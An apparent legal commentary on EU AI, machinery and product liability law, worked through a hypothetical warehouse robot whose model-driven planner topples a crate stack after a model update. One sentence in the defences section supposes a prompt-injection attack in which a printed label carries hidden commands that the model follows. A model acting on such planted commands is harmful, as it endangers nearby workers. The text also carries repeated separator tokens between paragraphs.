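The meaning of "self-evolving" is not obvious. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, exclude software that cannot learn and only carries out programmed functions. Suppose the robot maker trains a neural network to recognise people and then freezes it. The network has learned from data but no longer changes. The recitals justify outside assessment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and most of these apply to a frozen network too. That is a good argument for including it, although the word "self-evolving" suggests excluding it.

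### Unfinished machines and later changes

The Machinery Regulation does give duties to one important kind of supplier, the manufacturer of *partly completed machinery*. This is an assembly, such as a robot arm without a tool or a task, that cannot yet perform a specific application and is only meant to go into a larger machine. The manufacturer must meet the relevant safety requirements, prepare technical documentation, supply assembly instructions and sign a "declaration of incorporation" instead of a declaration of conformity. The company that completes the larger machine answers for the result.

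A general-purpose model does not fit this category because it is not an assembly of parts. The company that supplies the robot's planner therefore has no duty under machinery law to explain how to build it in safely, as the company that supplies the arm does. The robot maker also cannot reduce its own duties by selling the robot before the software is ready, because a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application counts as complete.

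Responsibility can pass to whoever makes a *substantial modification* to a machine. This is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes the change becomes the manufacturer and must assess the affected machine again. This includes a business that alters a machine it uses, but not a consumer who alters one for personal use. Importers and distributors face a lower threshold, since they become manufacturers if their modification might affect compliance.

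In the warehouse case, the contract allowed the model provider to replace the model, so the robot maker probably foresaw the change. If so, it remains the manufacturer, and its original risk assessment should have covered new versions. If it had not foreseen the replacement, whether the change was substantial would depend on the remedy. Adding a sensor that checks the stacks and connects to the robot's safety controls might make the change substantial, but returning to the old version of the model would not, even though the danger was the same. The AI Act's definition of a substantial change is broader, since an unforeseen change qualifies if it affects compliance.

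If the change were substantial, a literal reading would make the model provider the manufacturer of a robot it may never have seen. I doubt lawmakers intended this, since the definition is mainly about guards and stability.

The accident might also be hard to reconstruct. The robot must record changes to the software installed on it, but the planner runs on the model provider's servers. The robot's record could therefore show no change in the weeks before the crates fell, even if the planner had changed.

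### The move to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists, in two sections, the EU product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. For products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk duties apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act leaves nearly everything to the product law. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

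Under Article 2(2) of the Act, only a few provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machines. They are Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk; a new Article 60a, which lets Member States permit tests in real-world conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, will apply once machinery law contains the high-risk requirements.

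The Commission must add those requirements through *delegated acts*, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council, either of which can block them. The acts must reflect the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) and of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

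Article 2(2) concerns only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), in a guide for machine makers, point out that AI in a robot can also be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as employment. The move would not affect a separate system that the logistics firm used to assign work to its staff based on their behaviour. A single system that is high-risk on both grounds is harder to classify. The amendment specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a Section A product also falls under Annex III, but it has no matching rule for Section B. Read literally, Article 2(2) would remove the employment safeguards as well, which seems odd given that the system combines two risky functions.

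### Is a robot's planner a safety component?

An AI system inside a machine is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and only if the product must undergo outside assessment. Arthur Cox notes that the AI Act's definition of a safety component does not depend on the definitions in product laws. As amended, it covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger either. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation or convenience, but under Article 6(1b) the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety.

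Article 6(1b) makes the warehouse planner a safety component because a bad plan can bring a stack down on somebody. This applies even though the planner's purpose is to fetch goods and it has no safety function, and even if its supplier describes it as automation and relies on Article 6(1a). The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat similar cases the same way. For example, a farm system that chooses where to spray chemicals may be a safety component because it could fail to allow for people nearby, even if its supplier only wanted to use less chemical.

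The rest of the robot affects whether the planner is a safety component. Under the guidelines, the danger must be more than theoretical, and the assessment depends on how much influence the AI has over the hazard. If a separate controller reliably blocked every plan that could topple a stack, a planning error would only delay an order, and the robot maker could reasonably argue that the planner was not a safety component. A laser scanner that stops the wheels does not support that argument, because it did nothing about the crates.

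Article 6(1b) also leaves out property, although the general definition includes it. If the same planner worked in a fenced area that nobody can enter while the robot is moving, a bad plan could destroy expensive goods but not hurt anyone. The planner would meet the general definition, yet Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back.

The planner is probably not high-risk even in the open warehouse. The robot is on neither of the Machinery Regulation's lists, so its maker can assess it without an outside body. The planner therefore does not meet the condition about outside assessment.

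| AI in the warehouse robot | Safety component under the AI Act? | Outside assessment under machinery law? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector that keeps learning and stops the arm | Yes, by purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that could topple a stack onto someone | Yes, because of what its failure could do | No | Probably not |
| The same planner in a fenced area | Doubtful | No | No |
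| Software that plans charging times to save electricity | No | No | No |

A robot that contains both the learning person detector and the planner is a harder case, because it needs outside assessment only for the detector. Under one reading of Article 6(1), the planner is also high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that must undergo outside assessment. Under another, only the detector is high-risk. The second reading fits the Machinery Regulation better, but the first would at least cover the planner, which caused the accident.

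The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may not settle such questions. They predate the final amendment, and they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The delegated acts have to cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), so the new requirements may not apply to the planner either. The robot maker is still responsible for the planner's safety under its general duties in Annex III, but there is no outside check and there are no specific rules on accuracy, data or monitoring. This gap results from lawmakers' choice of which machines need an outside check. The move to Section B did not cause it, because the condition about outside assessment already applied when machinery was in Section A. A single law that made the same choice would leave the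 same gap.

### What the delegated acts leave out

For AI that is high-risk, such as the learning person detector, the move does make a difference.

| Duty in the AI Act | Must the delegated acts reflect it? | What machinery law already provides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Articles 8 to 15) | Yes | Risk assessment, technical file, instructions and rules on control systems, but no detailed rules on training data |
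| Quality management (Article 17) and keeping logs (Article 19) | Yes | Procedures for series production, and one year's storage of some safety data |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Yes | Sample testing where appropriate, and a duty to report dangerous machines that do not comply |
| Keeping documents, correcting faults and cooperating with authorities (Articles 18, 20 and 21) | No | Close equivalents |
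| Who takes over the provider's duties (Article 25(1)) | No | Rules on rebranding and modification, with a narrower test for substantial modification |
| Help from earlier providers and suppliers (Article 25(2) and 25(4)) | No | Assembly instructions for partly completed machinery, but nothing from model providers |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | No | Member States may make rules on use |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | No | No equivalent |

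Omitting Article 27 changes little, because it never applied to systems that were high-risk solely as a machine's safety component. The article requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, but only if the system is high-risk because of Annex III.

Other laws make up for part of the loss of Article 26. The Machinery Regulation deals with design and construction and leaves the protection of people during use to Member States. A separate EU directive requires employers to provide suitable work equipment and to inform and train their workers. The logistics firm would therefore still have to protect its staff. But the deployer's duty to tell the supplier about serious incidents is not on the list, even though the delegated acts must make manufacturers monitor their systems and report incidents. The manufacturer may still hear of an accident from its customer, particularly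 if the customer wants a repair, but it is less likely to hear about a near miss.

The omission of Article 25 matters more. Suppose the robot maker builds its person detector on a general-purpose model that can interpret images. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 25(4) would have required the model provider to sign a supplier agreement. The move to Section B removed that requirement. The robot maker must still prove that the detector is safe, and from 2028 it will have to meet detailed requirements on data and accuracy, but it can get the model provider's help only by negotiating for it.

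Article 53 fills part of this gap. Article 2(2) limits the rules for AI *systems*, so model providers keep their separate duties, and the robot maker can still expect the documents that Article 53 requires for integrators, though these are less useful than a supplier agreement. But those documents are meant to help integrators comply with the AI Act, and the robot maker's main duties are now in a different law. A model provider could argue that it must explain the model in general terms but need not supply what the robot maker needs for its machinery assessment. A regulator might reject that argument, though the wording of Article 53 gives it some support.

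Authorities may also have difficulty getting information about the model. Article 75 of the AI Act, which lets them obtain it through the AI Office, is not among the provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machines. The machinery authority can demand the robot maker's technical file, including source code in some cases, but the robot maker does not have the model and so cannot hand it over.

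This is a hand-over gap caused by splitting the duties between laws. If lawmakers had kept them in one statute, Article 25(4) would have continued to apply to the person detector. They may have omitted the article deliberately, since cars and aircraft were already in Section B. But in the recital on machinery, they gave no reason for the omission and described the 2028 deadline as a way "to avoid a legal gap".

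The Commission can probably close only part of this gap. It can add health and safety requirements to Annex III, which binds companies that make machines and related products. The Commission might require manufacturers to hold specified test results for any model used in a safety component, so that a model provider that refused to supply them would lose customers. It does not appear able to impose a duty on the model provider directly.

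The move weakens the position of companies that make AI-based safety devices, but it does not explain the gap in responsibility for the warehouse accident. If the warehouse planner is not high-risk, Article 25(4) would not have helped its integrator under Section A either.

### The dispute over double regulation

Machine builders understandably object to having two laws cover one robot. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation, and few will have a department that can compare the two laws' definitions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French occupational-risk body, explains that the move should spare manufacturers from assessing an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under another.

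That benefit is smaller than it sounds. The Act already required Section A manufacturers to cover the AI requirements within the assessment procedure in their own product law, and it let them add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. The European Commission called this "a single compliance framework" in draft guidelines two months before lawmakers adopted the move. Lawmakers were also inconsistent in the amending regulation. They wrote in one recital that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but in another they justified the move by saying that the two laws "might lead to overlaps".

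The complaint is stronger when it is about inconsistency rather than duplication. The two laws define "safety component" and "substantial modification" differently, and a company could easily apply the wrong definition. The move does not fix this, because Article 6(1) still determines which AI the delegated acts must cover. A robot maker will therefore have to use the AI Act's definition of a safety component to find out which machinery requirements apply.

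The main safety concern is that lawmakers removed known duties in exchange for rules that did not yet exist. EUROGIP accepts that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but warns that the effect will depend on the precise content of the delegated acts. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notice from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, describes the amendment as introduced at short notice and long contentious.

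Defenders of the move can argue that the Commission has little freedom to weaken the rules, because it must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* therefore describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That is fair for the listed articles, but not for Article 25 or 26.

Lawmakers took a more cautious approach to the products that stayed in Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit an AI Act duty for those products only where their own law already provides equal or better protection. For machinery, lawmakers removed the duties first and ordered the replacement afterwards. I think the critics are right, and the reduction in paperwork does not seem large enough to justify this approach.

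Consumers have a further reason for concern because machinery law covers some products that the public buys, such as e-scooters, and no employer is responsible for training the people who use them. Machinery law's safety requirements protect health, property, animals and the environment, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules also protect fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. Machinery law can still deal with discrimination that makes a machine unsafe, as when a person detector often fails to recognise wheelchair users. But a robot that unnecessarily films everybody it passes may be safe. Data protection law still applies to the filming, but the robot's safety assessment need not cover the privacy of the people it films.

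### Is machinery AI unregulated until 2028?

EU machinery law regulates AI in machines even before the delegated acts apply. The 2006 directive covers the safety of machines sold until January 2027, although the Commission found in 2020 that existing product safety law had gaps on AI and robotics. The Machinery Regulation then replaces it, with rules on control logic, remote connections and self-evolving systems. Outside assessment of safety functions that learn therefore begins about 18 months before August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements apply in full, although AI has no official machinery standards yet.

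The amendment that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products, including toys, lifts and robots, from August 2027 to August 2028. Machinery manufacturers would have had to wait until then for AI-specific duties even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

Machinery law might even apply the new requirements to more robots than the AI Act would. The AI Act generally exempts types of system already on sale before the deadline, whereas machinery law normally requires each machine to meet the rules in force when the manufacturer first supplies it. Unless the delegated acts include a transitional period, a robot sold in September 2028 would have to comply even if its design dated from 2026.

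Until then, manufacturers have no detailed duties on training data and do not have to monitor AI systematically after sale or file AI-specific incident reports. They can voluntarily follow technical standards written for the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes references to those standards, a high-risk system that meets them will be presumed to satisfy the machinery requirements on high-risk AI.

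A late delegated act would be more serious. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two, so the Commission should adopt the act by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers will need it well before then to have time for any redesign. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's duties will not apply to machinery again. The robot maker would still have to build a safe machine, but neither law would contain the specific requirements for its AI.

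## When must a model provider pay for damage caused by a product built on its model?

A model provider must compensate an injured person if its model was defective, the defect made the product built on it defective, and the product caused a kind of damage the law covers. The provider need not have been careless. These rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026. It is the EU's main compensation law for AI because the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

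The integrator is usually liable to the victim for the same damage, and the victim will find it easier to prove a claim against the integrator. A model provider is therefore most likely to pay when the integrator cannot, or when the integrator has paid and wants to recover part of the money from the provider.

### What the injured worker can claim

Suppose the robot maker in the warehouse case supplied its robots in January 2027. The worker with the broken leg can claim under the directive, and so can an insurer that has paid the worker's costs and taken over the claim. The logistics firm cannot claim for its own losses, because the directive protects only natural persons. Article 6 lists the types of damage the directive covers.

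| Loss when the stack falls | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost wages from the broken leg | Yes |
| Medically certified psychological harm | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | Only if national law compensates it |
| The worker's own phone, used privately and for work | Yes |
| Private photos on the phone, with no backup | Yes |
| Work files on the phone | No |
| Crates and goods belonging to the logistics firm | No |
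| The robot itself | No |

National law cannot cap total liability, and victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. Purely financial losses are not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it loses a customer's money.

The logistics firm is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot, although it may owe the worker something under employment or accident law. It would be liable as a manufacturer if it had developed the robot for its own use.

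### Is a general-purpose model a component?

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or is accessed online, and treats software developers as manufacturers. The recital on this point mentions providers of AI systems but not of models. This omission could matter because, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the boundary between a model and a system is uncertain. The AI Act regulates the two separately, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, so a model provider might argue that product liability applies only to the system.

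The recital's wording weighs against that argument, since lawmakers gave AI system providers as an example of software developers, not as the only AI companies covered. The provider could instead argue that a model is a file of numbers, and that the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "mere source code". But the planner runs and returns a plan that a machine carries out, and lawmakers covered software because running it can cause damage. The provider's argument is stronger when a person reads a model's answer and acts on it. *The Revised Product Liability Directive* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2026), a collection of essays by legal scholars, treats how far the directive covers services and information as an open question.

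A court may not need to decide whether the model itself is a product. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into or connected with a product. Components include *related services*, which are digital services without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The robot cannot fetch goods without the planner, so the planner fits this definition too. The recitals include the example of a voice assistant that controls other products, which is quite close to a model that directs a robot.

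Calling the planner a service raises one difficulty. Article 8 makes the *manufacturer* of a defective component liable, while the definition of "economic operator" lists providers of related services separately from manufacturers, so a model provider could argue that it manufactures nothing. That argument is probably weak, because the definition of a component includes related services and lawmakers wrote that they wanted no-fault liability to extend to them. Slovakia's new law counts providers of related digital services among the manufacturers of components, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of central and south-eastern Europe.

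### Who controls the model after an update?

Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the product defective and was integrated into the product, or connected with it, within the control of the product's manufacturer. In the warehouse, the manufacturer is the robot maker. It chose the model and built the connection to it, so the control condition was met.

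For liability purposes, a manufacturer controls a component and its later updates if it supplies them itself or authorises someone else to. The robot maker's contract let the model provider replace the model, so the new version was within the robot maker's control, even though the robot maker could neither inspect it nor stop the change. The model provider also kept control of its model, since it could update it at any time. Both companies can be liable for a defect introduced by the new version.

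The result might differ if the contract had required the provider to keep the same version of the model and the provider had replaced it anyway. The robot maker could argue that it never authorised the update, although a court might still find the robot defective because it carried out any plan it received. The model provider would be unlikely to benefit from its own breach of contract.

The outcome would also differ if the logistics firm had connected a planner of its own choice. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The robot maker would therefore not be liable for a defect in that planner, and the worker would have to claim from the planner's supplier. Under the recitals, the worker could do so only if the planner was a product, so the court would have to decide whether it was, a question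 it could avoid in the original case. The robot maker might still be liable for a fault in the robot, because a manufacturer must allow for the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to its own.

### Proving that the model was defective

The worker must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it comes with a warning. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the supplier presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and whether it keeps learning after sale.

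A robot that pulls a crate from the bottom of a stack next to a person fails this test. It is harder to say whether the model also fails it. Few people expect a general-purpose model to be right every time, and its provider never sold it as a warehouse planner. But companies do use such models to direct robots, and this provider's terms did not forbid it. It would be good evidence of a defect if the old version had handled the same racks safely for eight months and the new one regularly toppled stacks. A single bad plan among a million good ones would be much weaker evidence.

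Banning the model's use in robots would not automatically protect the provider. Article 15 prevents a company from using a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. The ban might still affect which uses the provider could reasonably foresee, though less so if the provider knew customers were ignoring it.

The two companies hold most of the relevant evidence. Once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records and present them clearly. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

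But the duty applies only to a *defendant*, and only to evidence at its disposal. If the worker sues the robot maker alone, the robot maker does not have to hand over the model provider's test results, because it does not have them. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The worker therefore has a reason to sue the model provider as well, even if the robot maker can afford to pay the whole claim.

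The directive also requires courts to presume a defect in certain situations unless the defendant proves otherwise. These presumptions help claimants more against the robot maker than against the model provider.

| What the worker shows | Claim against the robot maker | Claim against the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a defect |
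| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Promising, because machinery law covers control errors and falling objects | Difficult, because few such rules apply to models |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | Promising, because the arm toppled a stack | Doubtful, because the fall does not show that the model was at fault |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect is likely | Available but perhaps unnecessary | Probably the main route |

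The presumption for excessive difficulty was written for cases like this. The European Parliament and Council gave machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a link that requires explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example of complex causation. The worker does not have to explain how the model works, or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The worker only has to show that a defect is likely. Suppose a national court normally has to be 90% sure, and the evidence after disclosure makes it 60% sure that the new version was defective. The worker would ordinarily lose, but could now win unless the provider rebutted the presumption. These percentages are illustrative, since the directive gives no figure for "likely".

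The same presumption can apply to causation. Separately, once the worker has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

### How a breach of safety rules helps a claim

The presumption about mandatory safety rules connects product liability to the AI Act and machinery law. If the worker shows that the robot did not meet the machinery requirement on errors in control logic, the court must presume that the robot was defective. This applies even if no authority investigated, and even though machinery law itself gives the worker no compensation.

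The AI Act will help in other cases. From December 2027, newly supplied tools for ranking emergency calls will generally have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and logging. If a tool breached the accuracy requirement, a stroke patient whose ambulance came late could use the breach to have the tool presumed defective. According to the recitals, a product without legally required logging is also presumed defective, so a company would gain no advantage in court by keeping no records.

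The warehouse planner is probably not high-risk, so the worker would have to rely on the general machinery requirements, which bind the robot maker and not the model provider. The provider's duties under Article 53 are mainly to write documents, and it could argue that these are not safety requirements for the model. The systemic-risk duties in Article 55 look more like safety rules, but a court might decide that they are meant to prevent large-scale harm, not a broken leg in one warehouse.

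A weakness in the link between the regimes is that lawmakers gave most of the detailed safety duties to integrators. A victim can therefore use a breach of those duties against the integrator, but usually not against the provider whose model failed. The model provider can still be liable, but the victim has to establish the defect another way. Merging the laws would not change this unless lawmakers also gave model providers more specific safety duties.

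Obeying the law does not help a company in the way that breaking it helps a claimant. A court will take compliance into account, but compliance is a defence only if it caused the defect.

### Which defences could the model provider use?

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it supplied the product. That defence still applies to defects such as damage from a careless repair, but not to defects in software, updates or related services within the manufacturer's control. It also fails if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. In the warehouse, the model provider cannot argue that the model was safe when the robots went on sale, because the provider supplied the version that failed.

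The provider's most useful defence is that the robot's defect is attributable to the robot's design, or to instructions the robot maker gave the provider. If the robot described every stack as a row of separate crates and left out which crate was on top, no planner could have reliably avoided the accident, and the model provider should not be liable.

The case is less clear if the new version reasoned badly about stacks and the robot maker also left out a simple check on its plans. Article 11 does not specify whether the product's design must be the only cause of the defect or just one of several. If a missing check were enough, model providers could use the defence in almost every case, since an integrator can nearly always add another safeguard. That would be hard to reconcile with the recital under which any manufacturer in the chain can be liable if its own component is defective. A court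 should probably accept the defence only when the product's design explains the defect without any fault in the model.

The reference to instructions suits traditional components better than general-purpose models. A company that orders a brake made to its own drawings instructs the brake maker. The robot maker, however, sends its prompts to a running model and may never speak to anyone at the model provider, so a court would more naturally treat those prompts as part of the robot's design.

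A company also escapes liability under the *development-risk defence* if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. Engineers know that language models make planning errors, so the model provider would have to show that nobody could have found this particular defect, not just that the general problem was unknown. If a few hundred test plans with stacked crates would have revealed it, the defence fails. Because the provider keeps control of the model, under the recitals the test includes what became discoverable throughout the period of control.

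Countries may exclude this defence within limits. In June 2026 the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* that Finland planned to do so, as it had done under its earlier law. A model provider could therefore be liable in one country but not in another on the same facts.

An attack by an outsider is not a defence if the product was defective. If someone printed a label with hidden commands and the model followed them, the companies could not reduce what they owed the worker by blaming the attacker. But a company can avoid liability for a model that someone stole and released, because the company never placed that model on the market.

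### Companies that modify a model

Under product liability law, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If the relevant safety rules contain a test for substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

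The directive treats a company that retrains a general-purpose model very differently from the AI Act, which uses a one-third computing threshold. A short round of retraining that removed a model's safeguards would fall far below that threshold, but it could easily increase the risk enough to make the company a manufacturer under the directive. The company would have a defence if it proved that the damage came from a part of the model it had not changed. It is hard to see how anyone would prove that for a neural network, since retraining may alter millions of parameters at once.

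Many model providers let customers retrain models on the provider's servers. Under the directive, a modification that the provider authorises is within its control, even if the modification is substantial, so the provider may remain liable for a defect that the customer's retraining introduced. The provider could argue that offering the tool does not mean consenting to every result. The recitals support a similar limit for connections between products, but they do not mention retraining.

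Updates also complicate the time limits. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product first went on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. If a robot went on sale in January 2027, an ordinary update made it dangerous in December 2036, and it injured someone two months later, the claim against the robot maker would already have expired. A claim against the model provider might survive if the court treated the new version of the model as a separate product.

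The old liability rules continue to apply to robots sold before 9 December 2026, but a model version released in 2027 might come under the new rules. One accident could then involve both sets of rules, with the stricter new ones applying to the model provider.

### Who bears the final cost?

If the robot maker and the model provider are both liable under the directive, they are liable *jointly and severally*, which means that the worker can demand the full amount from either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes instead that each company answer for the layers of an AI system that it controls. This would shift two risks from the companies to the worker, though it may seem fairer to the robot maker, which could not inspect the model. The worker would have to find out which layer failed before knowing whom to sue, and would lose part of the compensation if the company responsible for that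 layer had gone bankrupt.

If the model provider is based outside the EU, the worker can also claim from the importer or from the provider's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most non-EU model providers to appoint a representative to deal with authorities. The directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer, which appears to include the representatives appointed under the AI Act. A firm that agreed to keep documents and answer regulators' questions may therefore also owe the worker compensation for the injury.

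A company that has paid the victim can recover money from another liable company, which is called recourse. If the robot maker pays the worker €200,000 and a court finds the model provider 40% responsible, the robot maker could recover €80,000. If their contract validly limited the model provider's liability to €10,000, the robot maker would bear €190,000. The directive does not fix the shares, which depend on national law. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) anticipated that companies would need to reflect the new liability rules in their supplier contracts.

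The robot maker also has less help with evidence than the worker had, because the disclosure rules and presumptions are for people claiming compensation for their injuries. A company seeking recourse must normally prove the model's defect under ordinary national rules, unless national law lets it take over the victim's claim. The robot maker could therefore lose to the worker because the court presumed a defect, then recover nothing from the model provider because it lacked the information to prove one.

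The law explicitly approves one kind of waiver, in which a small software company and an integrator agree that the integrator will not seek recourse against the company. The company must have been a small enterprise when it placed the software on the market, which under EU definitions means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The count includes linked companies, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology group would not qualify. A start-up that later grew into a large company would keep the protection for software it released while it was small. The worker can still sue the small company directly, despite the waiver.

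It is less certain whether a large model provider can obtain the same waiver. The directive forbids contractual limits on liability only in relation to the injured person and otherwise leaves recourse to national law, which suggests that a large provider can. But if every firm could already obtain a waiver, lawmakers would have had little need for a special rule for small firms. National courts may reach different answers.

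### Open-source models

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university research group publishes a model without charge and the robot maker builds it into a robot, the worker can claim from the robot maker for defects in the model but not from the university. The robot maker then cannot recover the compensation from anyone under the directive. Victims lose little from this exclusion as long as the integrator can pay.

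A company that releases an open model, by contrast, may be acting commercially even if the model is free. Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or if it receives personal data in exchange and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Giving a product away in a sponsoring campaign also counts as commercial. The recitals do not cover a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, but a court could well find a commercial purpose in that case.

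The directive describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, but some model licences forbid certain uses. A model with such a licence might not qualify for the directive's open-source exemption, even if its publisher had no commercial purpose. The AI Act sets different conditions for its own open-source exemption, so a company could be exempt from writing documents for integrators and still be liable under the directive when its model injures someone.

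### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

A directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and many governments are late. Wolf Theiss reports that Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia have adopted their laws. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October 2026 and published it on 27 October. He found that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. The information on most of the other countries in the table comes from Faegre Drinker's June survey, and some of those countries may have acted since.

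| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Slovakia |
| Bill in parliament but not adopted, autumn 2026 | Czech Republic |
| Government draft only, autumn 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Romania |
| Draft law published, June 2026 | Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Early drafting or preparation, June 2026 | Ireland, Italy, Portugal |
| No significant public progress, June 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Estonia, France, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovenia, Spain |

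Article 2 applies the directive to products supplied "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 keeps the old rules for products supplied before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules would cover a robot first sold on 9 December itself. Hungary and Slovakia avoided this gap by applying their laws to products supplied after 8 December.

The national laws will also differ in substance, although Article 3 generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than the directive. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for difficult cases, so a claimant there would need to show only that proof was difficult. This change is hard to reconcile with Article 3, but it would help a worker suing a model provider, since that presumption is probably the main route to such a claim.

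In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that law may not clearly cover software. Bulgaria's draft law would cover the delay by applying retroactively to products supplied from 9 December. Without such a rule, two workers hurt by identical robots could have quite different claims against the same model provider, one under a German act that expressly covers software and the other under an Austrian law from 1988.

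## Which harms does no European regime cover?

Under European law, the injured warehouse worker has a good claim for the broken leg, but the logistics firm has little recourse for its damaged goods. The AI Act, machinery law and the Product Liability Directive deal best with physical injury from products already on the market. They do much less about lost money, discrimination, bad advice, and damage that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

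### Who pays for the broken leg?

Suppose the robot maker supplied the robots to a firm in late January 2027, just after the Machinery Regulation began to apply, and the firm's country had adopted the new Product Liability Directive. The model provider replaced the model in September, and the stack fell in October. When it fell, the law required the following of each party.

| Party | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Product Liability Directive |
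|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Documents for authorities and integrators, plus risk and security duties if the model carries systemic risk | Nothing | Compensation if the model was defective and made the robot defective |
| Robot maker | Measures to support its staff's understanding of AI | Safe design, risk assessment, technical file and instructions | Compensation if the robot was defective |
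| Logistics firm | Measures to support its staff's understanding of AI | Nothing, though workplace safety law applies | Nothing, as a mere user |

The duty on staff knowledge comes from Article 4 of the AI Act, which the European Union softened in July 2026 so that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 4 applies to the planner only because the planner is probably not high-risk. If it were, moving machinery to Section B would have removed Article 4 too, and the duty would be lighter even though the system was more dangerous.

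The worker may first receive money from workplace accident insurance, and the insurer can then take over the claim against the robot maker. That claim is strong, because a court would probably treat an arm that topples a stack as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. Under the rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a third party's conduct does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, so the robot maker would owe the same amount even if the logistics firm was careless too, for example by putting a walkway beside the racks. Only fault by the worker, or by someone for whom the worker is responsible, can reduce that amount.

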